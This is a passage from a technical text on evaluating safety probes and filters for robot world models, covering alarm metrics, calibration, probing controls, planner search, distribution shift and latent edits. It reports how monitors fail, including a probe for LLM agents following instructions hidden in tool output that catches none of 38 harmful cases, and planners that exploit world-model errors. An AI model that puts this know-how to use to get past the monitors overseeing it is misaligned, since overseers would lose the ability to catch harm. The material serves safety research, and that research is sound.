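| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
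| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all readings that are correct, is just under 99.0%. A probe that never raised an alarm would reach 99.9%, even though it would miss every injury.

Recall is the share of harmful states that set off an alarm, which is 95% here. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 95/1,094, or 8.7%. About 91% of alarms are false, so a person who has to respond to them may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

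Precision depends on how common harm is:

$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful states}}{\text{safe states}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{100}{99{,}900} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \approx 0.095$$

If harm were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be right. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe states, the same probe would raise 950 right alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. An overseer could learn almost nothing from that figure about alarms on the working arm. For half of the arm's alarms to be right at the original rate of harm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

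Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe states the probe clears. It is 97% for this probe and 50% for the silent probe, so it shows when a probe ignores the rare class. But the 97% doesn't show that there were 999 false alarms.

The probe causes about 10.5 needless stops for every harmful state it catches, so its alarms are worth having if the harm is more than 10.5 times as bad as a stop. That is probably true of an injured hand, but may not be true of a broken cheap vase. Doctors make the same calculation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for ovarian tumours with a recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. The paper advises against accuracy and the F1 score because neither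 properly accounts for how bad each kind of error is, and because a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than the correct model on both.

### Ranking and calibration

All these figures belong to one alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises every threshold at once. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful state gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half:

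$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{safe}})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the 95 harmful states the probe caught all rank above the 98,901 harmless states it cleared, so 94.05% of all pairs are in the right order. Only the pairs that match a missed harmful state with a false alarm, 0.05% of the total, are certain to be in the wrong order. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.94 to 0.9995 while the number of false alarms stays at 999.

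A probe with a high AUROC can even miss every harmful state when the false-alarm rate must be low. Suppose 6% of safe states outscore every harmful state, and every harmful state outscores the remaining 94%. The AUROC is 0.94, but at a threshold that flags 5% of safe states, the probe detects no harmful ones.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a language-model agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 harmful cases. Two other monitors, set to allow 10%, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The test was small, with two fewer harmful cases than Gao's planned minimum.

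Gao counted alarms per case, and each case contained ten attempts at the same task, so false alarms accumulate. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of safe cases would have at least one. Likewise, the injury probe's false-alarm rate of 1% per state would interrupt 18% of harmless reaches if each reach involved 20 independent checks.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is misleading for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that readers of an ROC curve can mistake a low false-alarm rate for reliable alarms, and recommend plotting precision against recall. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call AUROC misleading, since it measures ranking and was never meant to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. But they also say that no AUROC value can show that a model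 is useful. An overseer can accept both arguments and still ask for precision and recall at the threshold in use.

A probe is calibrated if harm follows in about 30% of the states to which it gives a probability of 30%, and so on for other values. If the injury probe gave a probability of 90% at each of its 1,094 alarms, calibration would require harm to follow about 985 of them, but it follows only 95. As with cost heads, training on a balanced set of examples can cause such overestimates. The AUROC wouldn't reveal them, because dividing every probability by 100 leaves it unchanged. A probe can also be calibrated but no help in choosing a movement, for example if it gives every state a probability of 0.1%, the overall frequency of harm.

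### Controls for a good score

A flexible probe may score well because it has learned the answers itself, in which case its score shows little about the latent. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a collection of texts a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar didn't help predict these labels, so a probe had to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

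| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorising. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the language model encodes parts of speech. For the arm, researchers could randomly label each arrangement of the table "harmful" or "safe" and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

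If recorded collisions tend to happen late in a movement, a probe can also get a misleadingly high score by detecting how far the arm has moved. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in the text. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer match the individual cases. Probes with the real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

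*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label in a control task never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. How well a probe can memorise therefore depends on the latent as well as the probe, so low selectivity is better treated as a warning than as a measure of what the latent lacks.

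Another control is to train a classifier on the raw observations with the same labels. For a probe that reads predicted latents, the classifier should get the planned actions and the camera images up to the moment of decision. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the world model computes anything special about harm. As Gao points out, the latent can't hold more information about the outcome than its inputs do, but it can make that information easier to extract.

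In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on a language model's internal activations to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their baseline, a classifier that used only word statistics, did much worse on new data, so individual words do not account for the probes' success. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another baseline that does not use activations, this time for a robot policy. It measures how much the chosen action varies across slightly altered copies of one image.

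Splitting the data by episode, as in the point-cloud study, prevents a probe from scoring well on the test set by memorising near-identical frames from training. The episode is also the right unit for counting evidence. If the 100 harmful states came from 20 accidents of five frames each, the five missed frames could be one whole accident or the last frame of five different ones. Recall is 95% either way, but only in the first case does an accident happen with no warning at all.

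### When a planner chooses among the plans

A test set contains plans that somebody recorded. A planner looks for plans that score well, and this changes which errors matter. Suppose 100 harmful plans all reach the cup faster than any safe plan, so the planner prefers every one of them to the safe ones. The probe catches 98% of harmful plans, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one harmful plan passes is

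$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The planner then carries out the best plan that passed, so the arm does harm about 87% of the time even though the probe misses only 2% of harmful plans. For the arm to do harm only 2% of the time, the probe would have to miss no more than about one harmful plan in 5,000.

The 87% figure assumes that the probe's misses are independent, which is a strong assumption because similar plans have similar latents. If the probe always missed either all 100 or none, the chance of at least one miss would be 2%. As with safety filters, a search that uses the probe's own score can push the chance above 87%.

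Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse, in which estimates for whichever option was selected are systematically too high. Smith and Winkler introduced it in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. Good test results do not rule it out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, but whose best-looking choice is worth nothing, because the optimiser picks from a region with little data, where the model is wrong.

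Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in released world models. In one task, a planner using DINO-WM had to find a route through a door between two rooms. It refined its plan in 30 rounds, and the researchers executed the current plan after each one. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plans failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round.

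The predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones with an AUROC of 0.51, little better than guessing. A check for unusual predicted latents did no better, because the failing plans ended in predicted states that looked realistic.

The damage varied across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. In the two-room task, the failing plans also exploited recorded positions that disagreed with the images. All these experiments concern the distance to a goal, so they don't show how often a planner would defeat a harm probe. They do suggest measuring this by running the planner's full search in a simulator, executing the plans it chooses and calculating the probe's recall on those plans.

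Tian and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A small network infers the actions from the predicted latents, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. It targets false predictions, so it would not correct a probe that misjudges an accurate prediction.

### New data and new versions of the model

Situations can also differ from a probe's training data even when no planner selected them. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, so the numbers below may not apply to world models.

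McKenzie and colleagues published their high-stakes probes in June 2025. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, where the mean AUROC was above 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. At the injury example's much lower base rate, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only 43 of 1,042 alarms were correct, a precision of 4%. Calibration was uneven across the datasets, and some errors were crude. For example, the probe flagged a harmless story about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency".

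In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (October 2026) studied how far training on one kind of conversation prepares a probe for others, and found that it depended on the concept.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on other kinds: synthetic data | AUROC on other kinds: real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
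| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within one kind of conversation, all three concepts were about equally easy, and 7 to 11 synthetic examples were enough for half of the possible improvement. The concepts differed in how well examples of one kind substituted for another. For $K$ kinds and a transfer AUROC of $T$, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set needs

$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

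times as many examples as a set of the right kind alone. With perfect transfer, $R$ is 1. With none, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$. The estimate was within a factor of two on most of the test sets.

A robot's builders could run the same check by training a probe on broken vases and spills and testing it on blows to the hand. If $T$ were 0.6 across four kinds of accident, $R$ would be 3.4, and the builders would need recordings of every kind, including injuries, which they are least likely to have recorded.

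A probe can fail when inputs are longer than those it was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 13.69% of harmful requests in short inputs and 99.13% in long inputs, where large amounts of ordinary code surrounded the request. Averaging over a long rollout could dilute the signal from one dangerous step in the same way.

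Updating a model can raise a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold even when the probe ranks cases almost as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing language models with later versions. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 across all 18. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more safe cases cross the threshold. In the injury example, the higher rate would produce about 15,100 false alarms instead of 999.

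Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. Recall is harder to recheck because doing so requires labelled examples of harm.

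## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still read something that the world model ignores when it predicts. Suppose the latent holds only the gripper's position $g$ and the hand's position $h$ along one line, and the dynamics model is

$$f(g, h, a) = (g + a,\; h)$$

A probe reads the hand's position perfectly, but in the rollout the gripper passes through the hand without moving it. A reporter could still detect the overlap by comparing the two positions, but it could not determine from this rollout where the blow would push the hand or whether the arm would trap it against the table.

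A model may also rely on a quantity that no linear probe finds. An object that slows from 10 to 9 cm per second in one step has the same drag as one that slows from 20 to 18, because drag depends on the ratio of the two speeds. If the latent holds these two speeds, any weighted sum of them, apart from the bias, is twice as large for the faster object, so no linear probe gives the right drag across many speeds. A dynamics model with several layers can still compute the ratio and use it.

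### Objects that look alike

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated environment called PokeWorld to measure both kinds of mismatch. A robot finger pushes one object around a flat arena. Every object looks the same, but its mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ change from episode to episode. Its velocity $v$ follows

$$m\,\dot v = k\,d^{3/2}\,n - \gamma m v + f_{\text{wall}}$$

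where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object and $n$ is the direction of contact. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass. Stiffness determines how high and how brief the peak in contact force is, and it hardly affects the motion.

The researchers trained small joint-embedding models on the same 4,000 episodes, varying which sensors each model received and which it had to predict. They then froze the models and fitted linear probes to the latent state after 16 steps. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network to estimate the same three quantities directly from the recordings. The table gives $R^2$ for recordings that include contact.

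| Inputs | Must predict, besides future latents | Stiffness | Mass | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Nothing | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Recurrent network on all inputs | – | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Probes, including small nonlinear ones, could not read stiffness from a model that received touch readings without having to predict them. They could read it from a model that had to predict touch, even if that model saw only images. Tan and colleagues explain this by the squared-error loss, which is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome. Encoding a quantity reduces the loss only if the quantity shifts that average, and stiffness shifts future touch readings far more than future images. When they removed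 the frames with contact from the touch loss, the $R^2$ for stiffness fell from 0.49 to zero.

The image-only result of 0.43 is a little surprising, since the recurrent network scored −0.03 for stiffness when given only the object's path in the images. The finger's recoil may explain the difference, because the network's input left out the finger's path.

How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well a probe can read the object's velocity. For image-only models, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.30 with next-step prediction alone and 0.64 when the model also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead. Velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the frame 16 steps later.

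Recordings of a real robot arm showed the same pattern for force. A probe on an untrained encoder that received force readings recovered force on new tasks with an $R^2$ of 0.91, because the encoder passed the readings on so directly. After the model was trained only to predict future latents, the $R^2$ was −0.16. When it was also trained to predict force and the arm's pose, the $R^2$ was 0.88. Training can therefore make a quantity unreadable to a probe even when a sensor supplies it at every step.

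### When forecasts and probes disagree

To find out whether a model uses a quantity, Tan and colleagues compared its forecasts with the simulator. They regressed the forecast $\hat y$ (how far an object glides, say) on the hidden quantity, did the same for the true outcome $y$, and divided the slopes:

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y}}{\beta_y}$$

Suppose each extra unit of drag shortens the true glide by 4 cm. The slope ratio is 1 if the forecast glide also shortens by 4 cm, 0.25 if it shortens by 1 cm, and 0 if it does not change. A negative ratio means the forecast changes in the wrong direction.

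Linear probes read drag poorly from recordings with contact, where the object rarely glided freely. They did much better on pure glides, but still fell well short of the recurrent network's 0.99. The forecasts for those glides were somewhat too short overall, but they varied with drag almost exactly as the physics requires, with a slope ratio of 1.04.

This does not show that the model stores an estimate of drag. In another test, the forecast began just as the finger let go of a moving object, and the same model's slope ratio was about −0.03. The model may only be continuing a slowdown already present in its input. That would be enough to predict the rest of a glide in progress, but not how far a cup will slide after the arm knocks it.

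Tan and colleagues also trained a model to expose the hidden quantities by giving it the object's position and velocity as inputs and adding targets in which each hidden quantity appeared as a linear term. A linear probe then read drag on the pure glides almost perfectly, yet the model wrongly forecast longer glides for objects with more drag. An overseer who saw only the probe's score would have judged this model the better one.

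The next table compares the model with extra targets to a model without them and a model that received the true values. Each cell gives the probe's $R^2$, then the slope ratio. For mass and stiffness, the ratio applies to the predicted difference between two actions from the same state. For drag, it applies to the forecast after the finger lets go.

| Quantity | No extra targets | Extra targets | True values supplied |
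|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.84 / 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Drag | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read, but they did not make the model better at predicting what a push does. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no effect, the model's error was 0.72 with the extra targets and 0.68 without them. Both models did worse than always predicting the average effect, which would have given an error of 0.51.

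The researchers froze the model that had extra targets and trained new forecasting networks on its latents. A network trained to predict future latents had an error of 0.34, and supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness barely helped. A network trained on the difference between the two actions' outcomes had an error of 0.19, so the latent was not the main obstacle. For the arm at the table, this means a probe might correctly read that a pan is heavy while the rollout moves it as if it had average weight. A reporter that reads the rollout would then underestimate the blow.

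PokeWorld is two-dimensional, and its models have only about five million parameters, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to large video models.

### Editing the latent

Slope ratios require a simulator that can vary one hidden quantity at a time. An intervention test changes the latent instead. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and score $s$, the smallest edit that produces a chosen score $s^*$ is

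$$z^* = z + \frac{s^* - s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The reporter from the first section had weights $(2, -1)$ and gave the latent $(1.5, 0.5)$ a score of 1.5, or an 82% chance that the vase breaks. To bring the score down to −1.5, the edit subtracts $0.6 \times (2, -1)$, which gives $(0.3, 1.1)$ and a probability of 18%. The formula guarantees this change in the reporter's output, so the test is whether the dynamics model, starting from the edited latent, now predicts a standing vase.

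In the classic experiment, described in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board or the rules. Linear probes for the contents of each square had error rates above 20%. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may have worked out the board by itself.

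Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one square, let the model continue, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised games that led to those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the board the probe found. Later researchers found a linear representation of the board, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that edits along its directions also changed the model's behaviour.

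Edits to video models have been harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tried to change how V-JEPA 2's encoder represents the direction of a rolling ball. They trained a linear probe for direction, removed the part of the latent it had read, trained another probe on the rest, and repeated this until new probes could read little about direction. They then edited the latents of new videos to make the ball appear to move at 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on different videos.

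Before the edit, the separate probe's readings were on average 82.9° from the target. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left them more than 50° away, and editing along 20 brought them to 11.9°. The encoder evidently holds many partial copies of the direction, so a model whose predictions don't change after an edit along a single probe's direction may still be using the quantity through the other copies.

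Joseph and colleagues showed that their edit changed the encoder's record of direction, as measured by a new probe. They did not run V-JEPA 2's predictor on the edited latents, so the result does not show that its forecasts depend on that record. In another experiment, they blocked attention between nearby patches and moments in some middle layers. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at recognising objects in still images hardly changed. The probe's reading of direction therefore depends on this attention, but this experiment did not test forecasts either.

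A weaker test uses the same probe to make an edit and to measure its effect. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe on the video model VideoMAE to tell possible scenes from impossible ones, with 70% accuracy. Adding enough of the probe's weight vector to the latents made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting enough made it classify every one as possible. This follows from arithmetic alone when the edit is in the layer the probe reads. The probe read layer 5, so edits in later layers couldn't change its output. Alam found that those edits had no effect and took this as evidence of where the model represents physics.

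Tests on recurrent world models come closer to what a planner needs. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports interventions on models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, with correlations above 0.95, as evidence that the models use the game states that probes read. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Liu and Chen edited the latent once, to change the velocity of one of two colliding objects, and the model then had to predict 12 further steps without new observations. The rollout had to match the simulator's result for the changed velocity. Random edits of the same size, and edits aimed at the wrong object or moment, had to fail.

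Edits confined to four directions in the 192-number latent were enough, but edits confined to one or two were not. Of three newly trained models, two passed in full and one failed when the objects did not collide. Edits to position failed the controls, so an apparent improvement in the rollout was not evidence of a specific effect. The training data included examples of changed velocities, which most world models are never trained on.

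None of these experiments edited a representation of damage or injury. A comparable test for the arm would edit the latent to put the hand in the arm's path, then check whether the rollout shows contact. It would also check whether irrelevant edits, such as changing the tablecloth's colour, change whether contact occurs.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an internal representation in a language model should meet to count as a belief, and treats each as a matter of degree. The requirements apply quite differently to a head that predicts injury.

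**Accuracy** requires mostly correct answers to questions the model should be able to answer. For the injury head, these would be about reaches with the hand in full view, scored by a measure that rewards honest probabilities, such as cross-entropy. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many properties can coincide with the truth in a dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested language-model probes that were over 80% accurate on plain statements. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

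**Coherence** requires answers to be consistent with one another. A single injury head meets this requirement almost automatically, because its probabilities for "injury" and "no injury" add up to 1 by construction, but several heads can contradict one another. Suppose they give a 30% chance of hitting the hand, 10% of hitting the vase and 25% of hitting at least one of them. These estimates are inconsistent, because the last must lie between 30% and 40%. The chance of injury within ten steps must also be at least the chance within five. Just as rewording a sentence shouldn't change a belief, moving the camera shouldn't change the answer if both views show the same facts.

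**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A head that recognises crushed fingers but needs new weights for burns would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a model could still track every kind of injury if it tracked each one separately. Such a model would be much harder to oversee, since the overseer would need examples of each kind.

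**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. This is the closest standard to what "belief" means for a world model, and the one an injury head is most likely to fail. In the usual design, the dynamics model does not take the head's output as an input, even if joint training let the head shape the latent. The latent may still contain something like injury that affects the forecast, for instance because an injured person pulls away or stops working. But if every recording ends at the moment of contact, the model never learns to predict what follows an injury. It might then use the hand's position and the arm's speed, while only the head turns them into "injury". In that case, it would be more accurate to say that the model predicts a fast blow to the hand and the head classifies it as harmful.

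Language models do fairly well by these standards. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and truth directions that are consistent across domains after training on diverse data. Edits along those directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Such tests are harder to run on a world model, because a researcher can negate or combine sentences at will, but a latent for a dinner table, for example, has no obvious negation.

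### When correlation is enough

An engineer could reply that a probe can work as an alarm even if what it reads isn't one of the model's beliefs. A smoke detector is useful because smoke reliably accompanies fire, and an injury probe would be useful if its signal reliably accompanied injury. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves accept that trusting a system doesn't always require looking inside it, for example when the system has robust and reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

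The reply is right when the alarm operates under the same conditions as in testing. Suppose the arm repeats the same movements in the same kitchen, the alarm can only stop the arm, and sensors record every injury. Conformal calibration can then limit the share of injuries the alarm misses, whatever the probe reads. Evidence that the model uses what the probe reads would help explain why the alarm works, but is not needed for the alarm to work.

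A probe that predicts injury from a correlated feature can fail when someone uses it to choose between actions. Suppose injuries follow 10% of movements when the person leans over the table and 1% otherwise. A probe that reads only whether the person is leaning can be perfectly calibrated on the recordings. When the person leans in, the planner compares a reach past the hand, with a 19% chance of injury, to a detour with a 1% chance. If the recorded arm took each route equally often, the average is 10%, and the probe gives 10% for both because leaning does not depend on the route. *Do-JEPA* (2026) builds on a related premise, that interventions can identify causal variables where observations alone cannot.

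More test data from the same arm would not reveal this failure. A direct test would try several actions from one saved situation, as An and colleagues did for the gripper's movement, and compare the changes in the probe's reading with the changes in actual harm. A probe that passed this test for injuries would be useful to a planner even if nobody could show that it read a belief, at least until the planner's search found actions unlike those tested.

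The reply also depends on reliable harm labels. If people label a hand "unhurt" because the blow isn't visible in the footage, more data labelled the same way will not expose the error. An overseer would need either another source of labels or some reason to think the probe reads the model's own representation of the hand.

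## Training the head with the world model or after it

An accurate reading is better evidence of what a world model learned to represent without harm labels if those labels had no influence on the model. If they did, the latent may encode an injury to the hand only because the labels trained the model to encode it. Some designers of latent safety filters fit a failure classifier to a finished world model, some add the classifier's loss to the world model's training, and some leave the world model unchanged and train a second encoder on the safety labels.

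### Where the gradients flow

Joint training minimises one combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{model}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{head}}\big(h_\psi(E_\theta(o)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the world model's weights, $\psi$ for the head's weights, and $\lambda$ for how much the label counts.

From the latent $(1.5, 0.5)$, the first section's reporter, with weights $(2, -1)$, predicted an 82% chance that the vase breaks. If the label is "broken", the head's loss pushes the latent in the direction $\lambda(1 - p)\,w$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step of size 1, the latent moves to about $(1.86, 0.32)$ and the predicted probability rises to 92%, even if the head's weights stay the same. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises only to 83%. In a real network, this shift comes from changes to the encoder's weights.

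A stop-gradient removes this effect:

$$L = L_{\text{model}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{head}}\big(h_\psi(\operatorname{sg}[E_\theta(o)]),\, y\big)$$

The operation sg passes the latent to the head unchanged but sets its gradient to zero, so the encoder learns as it would without the head. In code this is a single call, usually named "detach". *Action Shaping* (2026), which compares shared, detached and independent networks in policy learning, notes that the shared and detached versions compute identical outputs from the same weights. They differ only in what training changes. A head behind a stop-gradient is therefore a probe trained alongside the world model. It has to adjust as the latent changes, but this matters little once the world model has settled.

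In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model, but for the real arm that lifted the bag of Skittles, they trained the classifier after the world model.

Letting the head's gradient into the main network can make the network worse at its original task. In preliminary experiments for *Wiring Matters* (2026), a head on a robot policy learned to predict how the robot could act on the objects it saw. When the head's gradient reached the main network, the robot stopped following instructions properly, and a stop-gradient prevented this. The prizewinning robot policy in *Learning to Fold* (2026) instead lets every head's gradient through but keeps the loss weights small.

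The head's gradient can also train the dynamics model, as well as the encoder. Zhu and colleagues did this by applying their head for the positions of two balls to predicted latents as well as observed ones. They kept the head as shallow as possible because a deeper one learned more of the task itself and left less for the world model to learn.

A separate encoder $E_s$ has its own weights and learns only from the safety labels. It can keep details that the world model's encoder drops, and it leaves the planner unchanged. The world model predicts only its own latents, though, so a classifier on $E_s$ can evaluate an action proposed now but not the tenth step of an imagined rollout, unless someone also trains a dynamics model for the latents of $E_s$.

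### Three filters in one maze

Mootz and colleagues built all three designs for a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. In each episode they fixed a block in one of seven places. The encoders received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. Each action was five consecutive pushes, and it counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If a filter refused an action, the ball braked instead.

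Toso and colleagues had developed the world model for unstable systems. It learns to predict the next latent and to recover a series of actions from the latents before and after those actions. For joint training, the researchers added a head that predicted the safety label, with $\lambda = 1$. The separate encoder was a smaller network with a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192. All three designs learned from the same 1,600 episodes of random actions.

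To compare the latents without relying on one classifier, Mootz and colleagues sorted similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into nine. Each combination of a latent group and an action group is a cell. If cell $j$ contains $n_j$ safe actions and $h_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,h_j \ge 1} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

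Suppose 100 safe and 10 harmful reaches of the arm fall into three cells. The first has 40 safe reaches and no harmful ones, the second has 50 safe and one harmful, and the third has 10 safe and nine harmful. The overlap, which is the share of safe reaches in cells that also contain harmful ones, is $(50 + 10)/100 = 60\%$. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded harmful reach must refuse the second and third cells, and therefore at least 60% of the safe reaches. Refusing only those two cells achieves this minimum. The same argument shows that the minimum equals the overlap for any encoder.

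The overlap is less informative about filters in practical use. In the example, a single harmful reach ruled out 50 safe ones. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent, from 100% with one cell to zero with a separate cell for every action, so it is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution. It does not limit how well a trained classifier can do, because a classifier can also distinguish latents within a cell.

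The researchers then trained the same small classifier on each latent and used conformal calibration with a permitted miss rate of 2%. They also made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed, goal and action but the block in different places, so that the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter distinguished a pair if it rejected the action in the hazardous scene and accepted it in the safe one.

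| | Classifier on frozen world model | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Paired scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards due to the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The paired scenes show most directly that the frozen world model's encoder had dropped the block, although it was in the images. In that model's latent, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116, so in those 116 it let the ball run into the block. Joint training raised the distance to 1.1%, which means the latent kept a faint trace of the block. In the separate encoder's latent, the distance was 88%.

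Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit something in 48% of all episodes. The separate encoder's filter reduced this to 7%. The other two filters reduced it to 4% and 1%, mainly by stopping the ball. With those two filters, the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

These results come from one environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two latents. The separate encoder also differs in more than where the labels enter. It has a different architecture and was also trained on a second target, the time the ball needed to brake. In the planner test, its filter used the classifier trained with the encoder. That classifier refused slightly more safe actions (19%) and distinguished slightly fewer pairs (79%).

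Missing information does not explain the whole difference in refusals. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the exact positions of the ball and block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder's latent. Part of the separate encoder's advantage must therefore come from arranging the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

### Why the labels changed so little

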